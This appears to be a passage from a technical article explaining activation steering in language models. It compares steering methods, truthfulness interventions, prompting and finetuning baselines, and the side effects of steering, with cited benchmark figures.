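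| | Steering vector | The word "weddings" in front |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | −12.5% | −11.0% |
| Other sentences | −0.6% | +13.2% |

The vector made wedding text easier to predict by as much as the word did, without making other text harder to predict. But a stray word in front of a sentence is a poor prompt, and a suitable title would have been a fairer comparison. The perplexity test added the vector at layer 16, where it affected the topic less than at layer 6, so the setting that produced the 90% may have worse side effects.

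### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from one pair of prompts also contains accidents of their wording. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), therefore average the differences over hundreds of pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Averaging the activation differences across the pairs keeps what those differences have in common and cancels much of the rest. Contrastive activation addition then adds the same resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. The method was tested on Llama 2 Chat, a post-trained model, with behaviours such as making up facts.

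The average effect can hide a lot of variation. If a vector makes a behaviour 20 percentage points more likely on 70 prompts out of 100 and 20 points less likely on the other 30, the average is still a gain of 8 points. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found this kind of variation in post-trained Llama 2 and Qwen models. For several behaviours, the vectors also stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), part of the cause was that the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even though the training pairs were balanced.

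How well a steering vector works also depends on where in the text its activations come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three post-trained models towards subjects such as dogs and coffee, and towards various styles, refusals and nonsense. They counted a completion as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. Vectors read from the last token of a prompt, just before the model began its answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time. Vectors averaged over finished answers succeeded 19.8% of the time, so averaging activations over many finished lighthouse articles would probably be a poor way to make a lighthouse vector.

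They got better results by stopping an example just before the target word. For dogs, the example was a few sentences about dogs followed by an unfinished one, such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They then subtracted the activations for the unfinished sentence alone, which removed whatever had nothing to do with dogs. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60.1% with an ordinary contrast to 86.3%. These figures are for the best layer and strength they found, so a user who had to choose in advance would probably do worse. They didn't test base models, but unfinished sentences are the kind of prompt that base models handle well.

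### Steering towards true answers

A vector can push a model towards falsehood. Turner and colleagues made one from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France", and GPT-2 XL then wrote that people who want to see the tower flock to the Vatican. The same vector failed on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Pushing towards truth is harder, because it requires a direction that separates true statements from false ones on any subject.

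Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for such directions in the base model LLaMA-7B. They joined the 817 questions in TruthfulQA to right and wrong answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and trained a probe on each attention head to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. The team kept only the heads with the most accurate probes. For the direction $\theta$ in each head, they tried the probe's own weights and the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. As the model writes each token, the program shifts the chosen heads:

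$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. A strength of 5 therefore means five standard deviations.

In the best-known result, steering raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a post-trained version of LLaMA. However, the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as true, and Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers truer but less helpful. Their main score therefore multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always declined to comment would score zero.

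The paper also reports that LLaMA-7B's probe accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than its accuracy when it wrote answers. The probe only had to judge answers someone else had written, and guessing would have been right half the time, so the gap doesn't mean the model knew the answers to another 40% of the questions.

TruthfulQA is a weak test of confabulation because its questions are about popular misconceptions and its answers are short. A base model that invents rugby clubs for an obscure player isn't repeating a misconception, and if it never stored the player's career, no direction in its activations can supply the right clubs. The directions also came from TruthfulQA's own questions, and the gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. Li and colleagues stress that the test covers only one aspect of truth.

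Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested vectors meant to make four post-trained models hallucinate more or less. The vectors, made with contrastive activation addition, worked as intended in seven of eight cases on two-choice TruthfulQA questions. The models then wrote free responses to 24 prompts, and a language model scored the hallucination in each response from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering against hallucination didn't reduce it. The test was small and nobody checked the language model's scores against human ratings, but it shows that a good result on TruthfulQA needn't carry over to longer text.

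### Comparison with prompting and finetuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at a time, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. They then gave the model ordinary instructions and steered it to bring the concept into its replies. A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the final score zero, as with a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the instruction.

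The models were post-trained versions of Gemma 2. These are the scores for vectors added at layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Finetuning all weights | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Vector trained on the examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Average difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

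The average difference, the simplest of these vectors and the closest to contrastive activation addition, scored less than a third as high as prompting. Some of the low scores may come from a poor choice of vector. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features come close to LoRA's score when people use labelled examples to select them.

The models in AxBench had learned to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage it wouldn't have with a base model. In Turner and colleagues' comparison on the base model OPT-6.7B, a prompt meant to reduce toxic language raised the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.200, while a vector made from "love" and "hate" lowered it to 0.112. A better prompt, such as the heading of a polite publication, might have worked better. AxBench's ranking therefore doesn't show which method works best on a base model.

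### Too weak or too strong

A strength that works in one context may be wrong in another. In the two-number example, a strength of 1 raised the probability of "lamp" to 73%. Suppose the article contains much more about the keeper's lunch, and its activations are (1, 9) instead of (1, 3). The same vector moves them to (3, 8), and "lamp" gets a probability of less than 1%. A strength of 3 would raise it to 73%, but in the first context it would make "lamp" 99.9% likely, and other words would almost never appear.

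*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as one of the main limitations of contrastive activation addition, because a fixed vector does not adjust to how much of the wanted behaviour the text already shows. Where the vector is added also matters. Activation addition changes only the first few tokens, so its influence probably weakens as the text grows and later words compete for attention. Adding the vector at every position avoids this, but it also pushes the model towards weddings where the topic doesn't fit, such as in the middle of a surname.

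Effective vectors can be much larger than the activations they are added to. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL towards anger with a vector nearly ten times as large, so about 90% of the resulting activations came from the vector and 10% from the prompt. The text was still readable. A wedding vector at a strength of 100 was too much, and the model wrote "I don't know what i n the being of it", followed by several short sentences about "my wedding" and "the wedding".

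Steering can also keep a model from ending its response. In Raj's free-writing test, 12 of 288 sets of responses included at least one that was still going after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 when it was steered against refusal or towards hallucination. One plausible reason steered text gets stuck in loops is that the same push at every token keeps favouring the same few words.

### A strength that changes with each token

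In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how a prompt changes a model's activations. They took a response a model had written under an instruction such as "be flattering", ran the model on it again without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each token. The instruction had changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a fixed vector makes the same change at every token.

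They then trained a steering method to imitate this pattern. It still adds a single direction, but calculates the strength from the current activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the direction $v$, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the steered activations match those the prompt produces. In the lighthouse example, suppose $\lambda$ is one third of the second number. Then $\lambda$ is 1 for the activations (1, 3) and 3 for (1, 9), which gives "lamp" a probability of 73% in both contexts. For (5, 0), where the text is already on topic, $\lambda$ is 0, so the vector has no effect.

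The team steered three post-trained models towards being evil, flattering or prone to hallucination. The table shows scores out of 100 for how strongly the responses expressed these traits, at the steering strength where they were as coherent as the responses to a prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
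| Fixed strength, trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed strength, trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength clearly helped when only one layer had a vector. It made little difference when every layer had one, perhaps because later layers can redistribute the effect of a fixed-strength vector to the tokens where it is needed. Much of the improvement over using the average difference came from training the vectors to imitate a prompt.

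On AxBench, the version with varying strength in all layers scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger, slightly above prompting on both. It did worse than prompting on precise formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these when they were in the prompt and at most 71.9% with steering alone. A single direction can make a model divide its answer into sections but can't specify how many. Combining a prompt with a vector worked best, at 93.1%.

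*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to write a new steering vector for each prompt. It scored 0.742 and 1.091 on AxBench for concepts it had seen in training, about the same as prompting, and 0.608 and 0.934 for new ones. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only a few numbers in the activations, each in proportion to its current value. In Llama 2 7B Chat, changing a single number in one attention head raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while the better of two methods that change the whole head reached 73.7%. The number changed was the best of about 32 they tried, so part of its lead may be luck.

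### What steering damages

A vector that produces the wanted behaviour can make the model worse at other things. Raj measured this for seven behaviours in four post-trained models, steering both towards and away from each behaviour, for 56 cases in total. In each case, Raj picked the steering strength that had the largest effect without lowering the model's score on any of three standard benchmarks by more than a set number of percentage points. Raj then checked on new questions whether the effect was real and the loss stayed within the limit.

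| Largest allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The vectors made the wanted behaviour about 12 percentage points more likely on average, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Most failures came from the losses rather than the behaviour. The check counted uncertainty against a case, so some failures at the 1-point limit may not reflect real damage.

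The steering strengths chosen to meet the 3-point limit on three benchmarks still worsened results on other tests. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 10.2 points. However, the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on post-trained Gemma 2 models, using AxBench's scores and measures of knowledge, mathematics, safety and writing quality. Stronger steering generally had larger side effects. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall. The table shows how the smaller model's scores, each on a scale from 0 to 2, changed for English instructions.

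| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Varying strength, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Heyman and Vandeputte's method, in the third row, strengthened the concept most but also reduced relevance the most. The average difference reduced relevance and fluency almost as much as it strengthened the concept. When the instructions were in other languages, the concept was usually as strong as before, but most methods reduced relevance more.

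The loss of relevance is the most worrying of these losses for someone trying to prevent topic drift. Turner and colleagues also found it when they steered Llama 3 8B to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. The share of positive continuations rose from 41.7% to 66.9%, but a measure of similarity to the prompt fell from 0.426 to 0.275. In all these tests, the vector steered the text towards something that didn't follow from the prompt. A lighthouse vector in a lighthouse article would steer towards the prompt's own topic, so it should reduce relevance less, though it could still make the text repetitive.
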